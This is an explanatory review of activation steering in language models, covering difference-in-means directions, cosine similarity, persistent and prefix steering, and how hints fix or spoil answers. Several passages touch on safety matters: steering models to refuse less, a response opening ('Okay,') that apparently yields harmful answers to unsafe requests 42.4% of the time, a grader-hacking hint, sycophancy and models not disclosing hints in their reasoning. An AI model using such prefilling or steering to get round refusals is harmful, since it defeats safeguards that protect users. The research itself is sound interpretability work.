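# Shared activation directions across different prompts, and what persistent steering fixes and breaks in language models

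## Activations, directions and steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's trained weights stay the same, and the wording of the question can too. A researcher adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state at some point in the computation, and everything after that point works from the altered state. Researchers have used the method to make models refuse requests more or less often, and to make them second-guess themselves less while solving maths problems.

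The more familiar way to change a model's answer is to add a hint to the question. A hint is any text meant to change how the model answers, from half of a worked solution to a bare claim that the answer is 12. Hints are not always available, though. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained models on maths questions with the first half of the reference solution attached, but a new question has no reference solution. When they removed the hints, the share of questions that the smaller of two models got right at least once in eight tries fell by 27.34%.

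Different hints may push a model's internal state in a similar direction, or each hint may have its own. If they share a direction, a researcher could use one vector in place of many hints, and add it even on questions that have no hint. Adding the vector is worthwhile only if the wrong answers it corrects outweigh the right answers it may spoil.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds up a list of numbers for each token layer by layer. Suppose the prompt is "17 × 6 =". For the last token, the equals sign, the model first looks up a stored list of numbers called the token's embedding. The first layer computes a second list and adds it to the embedding. Each later layer computes another list from the sum so far and adds that too.

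*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Vitenko (2026) uses for steering experiments in *VERS*, has 28 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers.

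Each layer makes its additions in two steps. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write them out roughly like this, with h for the activation of the current token:

h̃ = h + Attention(activations of this token and all earlier ones)

next h = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The MLP is a small neural network inside the layer that works on one token at a time. Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation. These are vectors shorter than the activation itself. At the equals sign, the head scores every token so far by comparing that token's key with the equals sign's query. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. If the weights were 0.7 on "17" and 0.3 on "6", the head would add a blend of those two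 values to the stream at the equals sign. A token never receives information from the tokens after it.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the equals sign into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from these probabilities. The new token then goes through the same layers. The model has kept the earlier tokens' keys and values in the key-value cache, so the new token can attend to them without the model processing those tokens again. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) steer through the cache alone by changing some of the stored keys and values once, before the answer begins.

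This design makes steering by addition possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 20, it therefore reaches layers 21 to 28. It also changes the keys and values that the model stores for that token in those layers, and later tokens keep using them even if the researcher has stopped adding the vector.

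### Directions and how to compare them

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations at some layer are (5, 6) and (7, 4) on two questions with a hint, and (2, 1) and (4, 1) on the same questions without it. The average is (6, 5) with the hint and (3, 1) without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4).

This is the difference in means, which is the average activation with a property or hint minus the average without it. The activation moved by (3, 5) for the first question and by (3, 3) for the second. Averaging over many questions is useful because whatever is specific to one question tends to cancel out.

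The examples in the two groups don't need to be matched in pairs. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a vector for backtracking, which means dropping one approach to a problem and trying another. They averaged the activations over passages in which a reasoning model backtracked and subtracted the average over their whole dataset. The model backtracked more when they added the vector and less when they subtracted it.

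A direction is a vector without regard to its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If a second hint moved the average activation by (4, 3), the cosine similarity between that shift and the first hint's would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. If the second hint moved it by (−4, 3) instead, the similarity would be 0.

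The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) share a large component, (3.5, 3.5). The first also has a small remainder of (−0.5, 0.5), and the second has one of (0.5, −0.5). "Shared direction" refers to the common component. A vector that replaces several hints would have to consist mostly of this component, because each remainder is specific to one hint.

Two vectors drawn at random in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance but still far from indicating the same direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven different prompt formats, using the same training samples each time. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. The formats used instructions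 and worked examples for or against a behaviour, not hints about a right answer, but the result is still a reason not to infer a shared direction from shared effects.

### The steering rule and what it leaves open

The rule itself is one line:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Steering an activation of (4, 3) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5 adds (3, 4), which gives (7, 7). A strength of 1 gives (4.6, 3.8). A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction.

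The method goes back to 2023, when Turner and colleagues published activation addition. They took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts (Le and colleagues give "Love" and "Hate" as an example) and added it to the model's activations as it ran. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of examples. This later version is still used as a baseline, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) calls it the standard recipe.

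Using the rule requires choosing a layer first. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute a candidate vector at many layers and token positions and keep the one that works best. Venhoff and colleagues avoid the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect the particular token, and choose the layer where the vector has the largest estimated effect on the next-token probabilities. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in a model with 8 billion parameters and layer 29 in one with 14 billion. The exact layer does not always matter much. Vitenko tried several layers of a 36-layer model and found that layers 22 to 30 behaved much alike, while steering at layer 18 was too weak.

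Strength is trickier because activations differ a lot in length between layers and between model families. A fixed strength can be negligible at one layer or in one model and overwhelming in another, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. For example, the activation (4, 3) has length 5, so a relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 1. Vitenko uses the same scale, and his main experiments on the small model use a large strength of 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation it changes.

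Researchers may add a direction at different token positions from those where they measured it, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) adds the vector at all prompt tokens in its experiments. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at layer 40, at every token position during generation.

The last choice is how long to steer. Persistent steering, which Zhu and Zhu call full steering, adds the vector at every generated token until the answer ends. They propose prefix steering as an alternative, which covers only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only that token. Some schedules, such as Vitenko's, fit neither definition. Vitenko starts after 256 tokens and continues until the model has finished reasoning, but adds the vector only at paragraph breaks.

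Any vector that is long enough will change what a model writes, so a change alone proves little about the direction. The usual check is a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with a random vector of equal length. Vitenko ran one for a direction that discourages a model from re-checking its own work, built from edited text descriptions of the model's activations rather than from hints. On 997 easy school maths problems, this direction shortened the output by 42.9%. Three random vectors, added with the same strength and on the same schedule, left the length unchanged or increased it by up to 18.9%. On the harder MATH-500, the built direction also lowered accuracy by 3.05 percentage points, while the random vectors did not lower it. The accuracy loss, like the shortening, therefore came from this particular direction and not just from the vector's size.

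Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) also compared their vectors with other structured directions of the same length. Their Llama model responded selectively to the direction made for the task, but their Qwen model also responded to several of the others. For Qwen, beating random vectors would therefore not have shown that the task's own direction was special.

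### A hint in the context and a push at every token

The model processes a hint's tokens once and stores their keys and values at every layer. Afterwards, the hint acts through these stored vectors and through whatever the model has already written under its influence. How much the hint matters at each token depends on that token's queries. The attention weight on "the answer is 12" might be close to zero while the model copies out an equation, and might rise when it states its result.

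Persistent steering has no such adjustment. It adds the same vector at every token, whether or not it is needed, and because each altered activation also changes the stored keys and values, the edits can build up over a long answer. A fixed vector's effect still varies with the activation it is added to, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, but the steering rule never reduces the vector's strength. Prefix steering is closer to a hint in this respect, because it changes some stored states at the start and makes no further edits.

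A steered model can evidently give the answer a prompt would have produced without passing through the same internal state, which is another reason not to treat the vector as the hint in another form. Shih and colleagues gave models prompts with worked examples, some correct and some with scrambled answers, and measured how far the correct examples moved the activation at one layer. They then steered the models on the scrambled prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. These ratios should not be taken as typical, because the vectors came from averaged attention-head outputs and the two tasks (putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish) were ones on which steering worked well.

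### Corrected failures and new regressions

A net drop in errors after steering can hide new errors that the steering introduced. The same is true of autocorrect. If someone types a hundred words, ten of them wrong, and six are wrong after autocorrect runs, the software may have fixed four words and broken none, or it may have fixed nine and broken five that were correct.

A corrected failure is a question that the model answers wrongly without the steering vector and correctly with it, and a new regression is the reverse. The change in accuracy measures only the net gain, which is corrected failures minus new regressions. On 322 school maths questions that the small Qwen model does not reliably solve, Vitenko found that steering changed accuracy by −0.16 percentage points. The vector could have produced this result by leaving nearly all the answers unchanged, or by correcting dozens and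 spoiling about as many.

There is reason to expect steering to fix some answers and break others. When Braun and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, the model shifted away from the intended answer on about a third of the items. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Such a shift doesn't always cause a regression, because the model may still give the same answer with less confidence. But it can change the answer if two options were nearly level to begin with. These sets concern a model's attitudes and personality, so the one-third figure can't be used to estimate how many right answers a vector built from hints would spoil.

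## How different hints change a model's answers

A model's behaviour alone can give a first indication of whether different hints work similarly, although hints differ a lot in what they add to a question. A partial solution, like those Le and colleagues used in training, contains steps that the model might not have found. A reminder of method, such as "think step by step", contains no part of the answer. A claim about the answer names one option and often a source, as in "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". With opening words, the researcher writes the first word or two of the model's response, such as "Okay", and the model continues from there.

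### The exponential tilt

Claims about the answer are the easiest of these to measure because each names one option. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They added the line "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" or the same line with "my friend" or "my dog" as the source. They chose X regardless of whether it was correct. Each model answered 800 questions hundreds of times with each hint and with no hint, which gave a good estimate of how likely it was to choose each option.

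The effect is simplest in log-odds. An option with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. If a source s names option i on question q, the model of Guo and colleagues is:

new probability of i ∝ old probability of i × exp(Δ)

new probability of any other option ∝ its old probability

Δ = α(s) + η(q, i)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one. This change, called an exponential tilt, adds exactly Δ to the log-odds of the named option and leaves the other options in the same proportions to one another. The strength of the source, α, is the same for every question, and η, the susceptibility of the question and the named option, is the same for every source. At every starting probability between 10% and 90%, η averages about zero, so a hint adds about as much log-odds to an unlikely option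 as to a likely one.

Suppose Qwen 3.5 2B, one of the three models, chooses A, the correct answer, 50% of the time, B 20%, C 20% and D 10%. The log-odds of C are ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The dog hint added 2.40 on average in this model, which would raise C's log-odds to 1.01 and its probability to 73%. The other three options share the remaining 27% in their old proportions, so A falls from 50% to 17%. The professor hint added 3.86 on average, which would raise C's probability to 92%.

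The effects on individual questions vary a good deal around these averages. The standard deviation of the dog's effect in Qwen was about 1.2. If the susceptibility in the example were 1.2 above average, the dog would raise C to 90%, and if it were 1.2 below, to only 45%.

If the dog had picked option A instead, an average tilt would have raised the probability of the right answer from 50% to 92%. The formula does not depend on whether the hinted option is correct, so the same influence corrects some answers and spoils others, depending on which option the hint names.

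### How well the tilt predicts new responses

If susceptibility is shared between sources, the effect of two sources on the model's answers to a question should help predict the effect of the third. To test this, Guo and colleagues set aside each question's answers under one source. They estimated the question's susceptibility from the other two sources and the missing source's strength from other questions, then predicted the probabilities of all four options. The table gives the average error as KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they match.

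| Model | Error using source strength only | Error using strength and susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.076 | 0.027 |

Adding susceptibility removed about two thirds to three quarters of the error. Giving each combination of question and source its own shift improved the fit to the full data only slightly, although it takes 2,400 fitted numbers instead of 802.

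The tilt is an approximation, because in Qwen the hint also sharpened the preferences among the options it did not name, so that odds of 3 to 1 became roughly 3.5 to 1. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

The size of the shift also depends surprisingly little on how strong the evidence is. When the prompt described a predictor that was right 25% of the time, which is chance with four options, Bayes' rule would give no shift, but the named option gained 2.70 in Qwen and 1.59 in Gemma. It still gained 2.00 and 1.72 when the predictor's stated accuracy was 0%. When the prompt named the source as "A malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to about 0.44 in both models but stayed positive.

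### Why a common factor in behaviour may not be a common direction

A shared direction would explain this pattern. If the hints from the professor, the friend and the dog all moved the model's activations in the same direction by different distances, α would reflect the distance, and η would reflect how strongly a particular answer responds to that movement. The dog's and the friend's effects correlated at 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. For unrelated mechanisms to produce this result, their effects would have to match question by question, which would be unlikely.

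Some agreement among the three hints is unsurprising, because they are the same sentence with a different noun. The agreement is weaker when the source is malicious. Susceptibility estimated from the three ordinary sources correlated with the malicious source's effect at only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma. Some answers may also be so unstable that any nudge changes them, whatever happens inside the model.

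A synthetic experiment by Guo and colleagues shows another way a common factor can arise. They trained a small transformer on invented questions with hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it for choosing whichever option the hint named. Across questions with middling starting probabilities, its responses to the two sources correlated at 0.80. But the reward training had also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, which are the baseline for measuring both responses. When the researchers added this change back, the correlation fell to 0.32. Much of the apparent susceptibility came from the shared baseline, not from anything the two hints had in common.

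The correlation did not fall to 0.32 in every version. When the questions already differed in susceptibility before the reward training, the same correction lowered it only from 0.91 to 0.87. The fall to 0.32 also depended on which questions and options the researchers included. So the behavioural pattern is a good reason to look for a common direction, but finding one requires comparing the activations themselves, for example by cosine similarity.

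### Opening words that lead to different kinds of reasoning

Opening words are much less uniform. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They fixed the first tokens of each response and let the model write the rest. Starting with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, even though these tokens contain no mathematics or instructions.

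Different openings led to different styles of solution. Across 2,000 responses for each opening, phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". A typical "To" response went through the solution in order, like a textbook.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the model's layer 24 activations while it wrote. For each one, they found the ten most similar activations in a collection taken from training documents and counted how many came from each kind of document. Compared with no fixed opening, "Okay" increased the share from synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written examples of working through a problem. "To" increased the share from explanatory mathematical text, and "Answer" increased the share from short question-and-answer pairs.

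This is somewhat indirect evidence against one internal effect common to all hints. The activations came from the text that followed the opening, so some of the difference may reflect what the model had already written. Counting similar documents also doesn't identify shared directions, since two openings could share a component even if most of their nearest neighbours differ.

Hints that move a model's activations towards the same kind of text can still affect its behaviour differently. "Okay" after a paragraph break and "Okay," on the same line both moved activations towards reasoning traces. On unsafe requests, the first led to harmful responses 0.2% of the time and the second 42.4% of the time. The opening "Problem" moved activations towards training text about how to reason, but the model got only 6.3% of the maths problems right. It restated the task and listed some steps without calculating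 anything.

The effect of an opening seems to come from the text that followed it in training. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training. Accuracy with the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, close to the 38.3% with "Okay". If this account is right, openings followed by similar text in training should have similar internal effects, whatever the words mean. "Okay" and "Chicken" would then be more likely to share a direction in the retrained model than "Okay" and "To" are in the original.

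The effect of a hint also depends on where it appears. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response raised accuracy from 38% to 69–71%, but inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to 23–30%. In those later positions, the activations moved towards reasoning traces only briefly. The same word can therefore help or hurt depending on what comes before it, which is a reason to be careful about applying the same influence throughout an answer.

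### Right answers that hints turn wrong

Hints can cause wrong answers, even without naming them, but they can also correct them. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a hint for each question about an image. A larger vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then answered the question with that hint in its prompt. One photograph showed three people in casual clothes sitting in a fire engine. Without a hint, the larger model identified them as firefighters. With a hint to look at their clothes instead of the writing on the vehicle, it correctly changed its answer to visitors.

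Training rewarded the hint writer for each wrong answer it corrected and penalised it for each right answer it spoiled by making it wrong. On 1,145 test questions, the hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku corrected 123 answers but still spoiled 54, raising accuracy from 78.3% to 84.3%. Claude 4.5 Opus was already right 91% of the time, so it had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The hints corrected 39 of its answers and spoiled 32, a net gain of seven. A general reminder to think step by step did worse with GPT-5 Nano, correcting 33 answers and spoiling 51.

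Hou and colleagues examined 40 cases in which a right answer became wrong after a hint. Most often, the hint drew attention to something prominent but irrelevant in the foreground. Least often, it mentioned invented details, which could send the model looking for something that was not in the image. In other cases, the hint pointed to the relevant evidence and the model still switched to a wrong answer. This suggests that some of the errors come from ordinary instability, since a model may give a different answer on a second attempt anyway. Without a comparison of repeated runs, we can't attribute all the spoiled answers to the hints.

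### When a helpful hint only looks helpful

Comparing a good hint with a bad one can be misleading without also and separately testing the question with no hint. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, asked vision-language models whether claims such as "the cup is left of the bowl" were true of an image. Some prompts also included a role hint, which listed the subject, the relation and the reference object. A preserving hint kept the question's roles, and a swapped hint exchanged the cup and the bowl. The models were told to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate.

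The gap between the two hints splits into two parts:

preserving − swapped = (preserving − no hint) + (no hint − swapped)

Each term is an accuracy. The first brackets give the help from the preserving hint, and the second give the harm from the swapped one. For Qwen3, the gap was 4.95 percentage points, with help of −0.72 points (95% interval −2.99 to 1.63) and harm of 5.66 points. The preserving hint looked useful only because the swapped hint lowered accuracy. On another set of 48 images, the preserving hint lowered accuracy by 1.39 points and the swapped hint lowered it by 10.59.

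Other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1-mini gained 2.41 points from preserving hints on the original images, and swapped hints did not clearly harm its performance. Ma and colleagues did not test a neutral hint of the same length, so the extra text itself may explain part of any change from the baseline.

The researchers gave Qwen3 pairs of opposing claims about the same image, such as "left of" and "right of". With no hint, it answered "no" to both claims in 19 of 96 pairs. With swapped hints whose fields were in the usual order, it did so in 49. It never got both claims in a pair backwards, so a simple tilt towards the opposite claim doesn't explain its errors. The mismatch between hint and question seems instead to have made the model more likely to reject true claims.

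Nearly all of the accuracy gap between preserving and swapped hints came from the swapped hints confusing Qwen3. A steering vector built from the difference in mean activations under the two hints might therefore mostly represent the absence of that confusion, rather than a direction for getting roles right. Adding it to a question with no hint could then do very little to improve accuracy. A vector built from the difference between a useful hint and no hint would avoid this problem, provided that the hint improves the answers.

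## Comparing the directions that different prompts produce

A researcher who has computed a difference in means for each of several hints might call the directions shared for any of three reasons: they have a high cosine similarity, they contain a common component that remains after averaging, or they have interchangeable effects, so that a vector from one hint steers as well as a vector from another. These properties don't always occur together. Researchers have found nearly parallel vectors with opposite effects, and vectors at right angles with similar effects.

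### Splitting a direction into two parts

A simple model connects cosine similarity with averaging. Suppose the direction for hint i is

vᵢ = s + uᵢ

where s is the same for every hint and uᵢ is specific to hint i. Suppose also that the specific parts are at right angles to s and to one another, and that they all have the same length. Write s² and u² for the squared lengths of the two parts.

In the cosine between two hints' directions, the specific parts contribute nothing to the sum of products, because they are at right angles to everything else, so the sum is s². Each direction has a squared length of s² + u², which gives

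cosine between two directions = s² / (s² + u²)

If s² is 0.64 and u² is 0.36, the cosine between two directions is 0.64. The cosine between one direction and s is higher, at 0.8, because only the direction has a specific part.

Averaging K directions leaves s as it was and shrinks the rest. The specific parts point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of their average is only u²/K, and

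cosine between the mean of K directions and s = s / √(s² + u²/K)

For four hints, the cosine between the mean direction and s is 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.94. With enough hints, averaging can recover even a small shared part. When the cosine between two directions is only 0.1, a single direction has a cosine of 0.32 with s, but the mean of twenty has a cosine of 0.83.

The mean direction should be compared with the direction from a hint that did not go into it. If four directions of equal length are orthogonal to each other, their mean still has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, because it contains each of them. Its cosine with a fifth hint's direction, also orthogonal to the other four, would be 0. Shih and colleagues included a held-out average of this kind among their equal-length comparison vectors.

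Real hints won't fit the model exactly. For example, two hints that both quote a person may have overlapping specific parts, and averaging would not remove the overlap. The shared part may also have little to do with answering questions. It will include any general effect of extra text, but adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the baseline prompts would remove much of that effect.

### What counts as a high cosine

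Random vectors give the lower baseline for cosine similarity. If two random vectors have length 1 and we rotate the axes so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016.

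The upper yardstick is the cosine between two directions for the same hint, each computed from a separate half of the questions. These two directions differ only because of noise, so the earlier formula for the cosine applies, with noise in place of the specific parts. A cosine of 0.6 between two different hints is no sign of a difference if the yardstick is also 0.6, but it means that the hints' directions differ if the yardstick is 0.99.

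The ceiling depends heavily on the amount of data. When Braun and colleagues drew 200 to 500 training examples, vectors from the same prompt format had cosines above 0.99 with one another. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied so much that the variation hid any differences between formats. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs.

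### One direction for each kind of hint

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of four hints and another for all four together. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The four were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, a hint about hacking the grader and an unethical insider tip.

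Every prompt contained a hint. To compute these directions, the researchers averaged the activations over responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint, then subtracted the average over responses that did not mention it. The directions therefore don't represent the difference between having a hint and not having one. The researchers used persistent steering to try to make models disclose what had influenced them.

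Only the largest of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, responded reliably. The table shows how steering changed its responses on GPQA. Each of the first four rows uses the direction built for its hint, and the last row uses the pooled direction on the questions from all four hints.

| Hint in the prompt | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | 22% | 16% | +6 |
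| XML metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| Grader hacking | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| Insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |
| All four, pooled direction | 20% | 12% | +8 |

(The net changes come from unrounded figures.)

The pooled direction worked as well as the four separate ones, which produced a net change of 7 points on the same 548 questions. With the pooled direction, about 110 responses started mentioning the hint and 66 stopped. In the two smaller models, the pooled direction lowered the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 2 points.

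The separate directions were also largely interchangeable. Nguyen and colleagues applied one hint's direction to questions containing a second hint. The effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the second hint's own direction, but at only 0.11 with the effect of the first hint's direction on questions containing the first hint. Some of the 0.87 came from measuring both effects on the same questions. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.41, a drop they attribute partly to the smaller samples.

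The cosines are harder to interpret. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the professor, the metadata and the insider tip had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, far above the random baseline. The direction for grader hacking had slightly negative cosines with all three. But the researchers chose a different layer for each hint, from layer 7 for grader hacking to layer 41 for the insider tip. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained for mathematical reasoning, found that the change from a steering vector became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers as it passed through the model. A low cosine between directions from different layers may therefore have little to do with the hints.

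Noise could also have lowered some of the cosines. For the metadata hint in Qwen 3.5 9B, only 41 training responses mentioned the hint, so directions computed from two halves of that data might also have had a low cosine with each other.

Nguyen and colleagues also built directions from templated responses that either mentioned or ignored the hint, and compared them at a single middle layer. The average cosine between hints was now 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen. Some of this agreement may come from wording shared by the templates. Steering barely affected the smaller Gemma model, even though its average cosine was as high as the larger one's, so high cosines alone did not guarantee an effect. The steering experiments used other layers, however, so they don't show that the common direction at the middle layer would have failed.

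The researchers also trained vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to make the model more likely to write a chosen text. For the professor hint on GPQA, these vectors steered about as well as the averaged ones, even though the two kinds were almost at right angles, with cosines no larger than 0.04.

Almost any vector of that length may therefore have worked, and the experiments did not include a random-direction control. For grader hacking, equal numbers of responses started and stopped mentioning the hint, which looks like the effect of an undirected disturbance. The effect on MMLU looks more directed, since steering with the professor direction made 29% of responses start mentioning the hint and only 3% stop.

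Even where the hints shared a direction, steering along it did not have the same effect as the hints. Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted wrong option on GPQA 71% of the time without steering and 70% of the time with it. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points for any hint. On MMLU, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%, while accuracy fell by 7 points. The shared direction seems to affect whether the model reports a hint, so these results don't show whether the hints changed the model's answers through a shared direction. All four hints also name an option, so they may have much more in common than opening words such as those studied by Wang and colleagues, which moved activations towards different kinds of training text.

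### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared seven prompt formats, whose vectors often had low cosine similarity to one another but steered about equally well. The formats combined three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples of it, and an answer already filled in. The researchers tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B chat, including willingness to accept a change of goals.

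The low similarity is partly due to where the researchers measured the activations. They measured at the answer in prompts that included one, and at the last token before the answer in prompts that didn't. The model computes different things at these two positions. Among the formats with the answer filled in, the most similar ones had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86. Among the formats without it, the cosines were only 0.32 to 0.44. Each vector was computed from 250 training examples, so noise was too small to explain such low values.

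But behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy to steer with the others, and the correlation was above 0.8 for many pairs of formats.

A small example shows how such different vectors can do equally well. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have a cosine of 0.36. Suppose a vector's effect on an answer is the sum of its components, each multiplied by the answer's sensitivity to it. If the sensitivities are (1, 0, 0), both vectors have an effect of 3, because the answer depends only on the first component, which is 3 in both.

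Now suppose that two questions have different sensitivities:

| | Effect of (3, 4, 0) | Effect of (3, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Question with sensitivities (1, −1, 0.5) | −1 | 5 |
| Question with sensitivities (1, 1, −0.5) | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The averages are still equal, but each vector works best on a different question, and one of them backfires. The thesis reports much the same pattern. Correlations between formats were far more mixed across individual questions than across behaviours, and some of the question-level correlations were negative. So vectors from two hints can have the same net gain but correct different wrong answers and spoil different right ones.

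Vectors that differ at one layer can also lead to nearly the same activations there. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to imitate a prompt's effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When it trained the vectors at all layers together, different methods produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those under the prompt. The vectors at earlier layers had already shifted the activations partway, so comparing only the vectors added at one layer would miss their contribution.

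### Agreement between questions

In the same experiments, Braun and colleagues also measured agreement within a single prompt format. They found that steering worked better for behaviours where the activation differences for individual questions had higher cosine similarity to their mean. For these behaviours, the model shifted further on average and shifted the wrong way on fewer questions.

The lengths of the differences also indicate how well they agree, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged. In the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the behaviours easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. In the simple model above, a ratio of 2 means that s² is a quarter of each difference's squared length, so the differences for two questions would have a cosine of about 0.25. A ratio of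 4 would give a cosine of about 0.06. Most of the change in activation could therefore be specific to the question, even for behaviours that steer well.

Agreement predicted steering success across behaviours, but it did not identify a better prompt format. When the prompts contained an instruction and no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so closely that, for most behaviours, a vector from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector, yet these vectors steered no better than the rest. One likely reason is that all the prompts for a behaviour used the same instruction, which would add the same component to every difference whether or not it helped to steer. A fixed sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" could do the same. High agreement between questions would then reflect the repeated sentence and would not show that the direction was useful.

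Both findings come from one model, and the thesis uses the same datasets as the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

### When averaging removes what matters

Averaging over questions is most useful when the desired change is the same for all of them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 2B and 30 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used an optimised string of text that made the model reply in German. They measured how the string changed the activations, then removed the string and added that change as a vector. At a strength of 2, each prompt's own vector worked for 19 of the 30 prompts, while the mean of all 30 vectors worked for 24. The mean had a slight advantage because it included each test prompt's own vector, but the result fits the idea that averaging cancels noise and keeps a common instruction to use German.

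In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested whether activations from step-by-step reasoning can help a model answer correctly when prompted to answer directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. They then replaced the last activation of the direct prompt with the activation at each token of the step-by-step response in turn. They called an activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

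For each question, they built a direction by averaging the recovering activations and subtracting half the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the direct prompt's last activation to point along this direction, without changing its length, rather than adding a vector to it. They did this only once, before the model wrote anything, so it was not persistent steering. They also tried the average direction for each task, and the recovering and failed averages on their own.

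| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |
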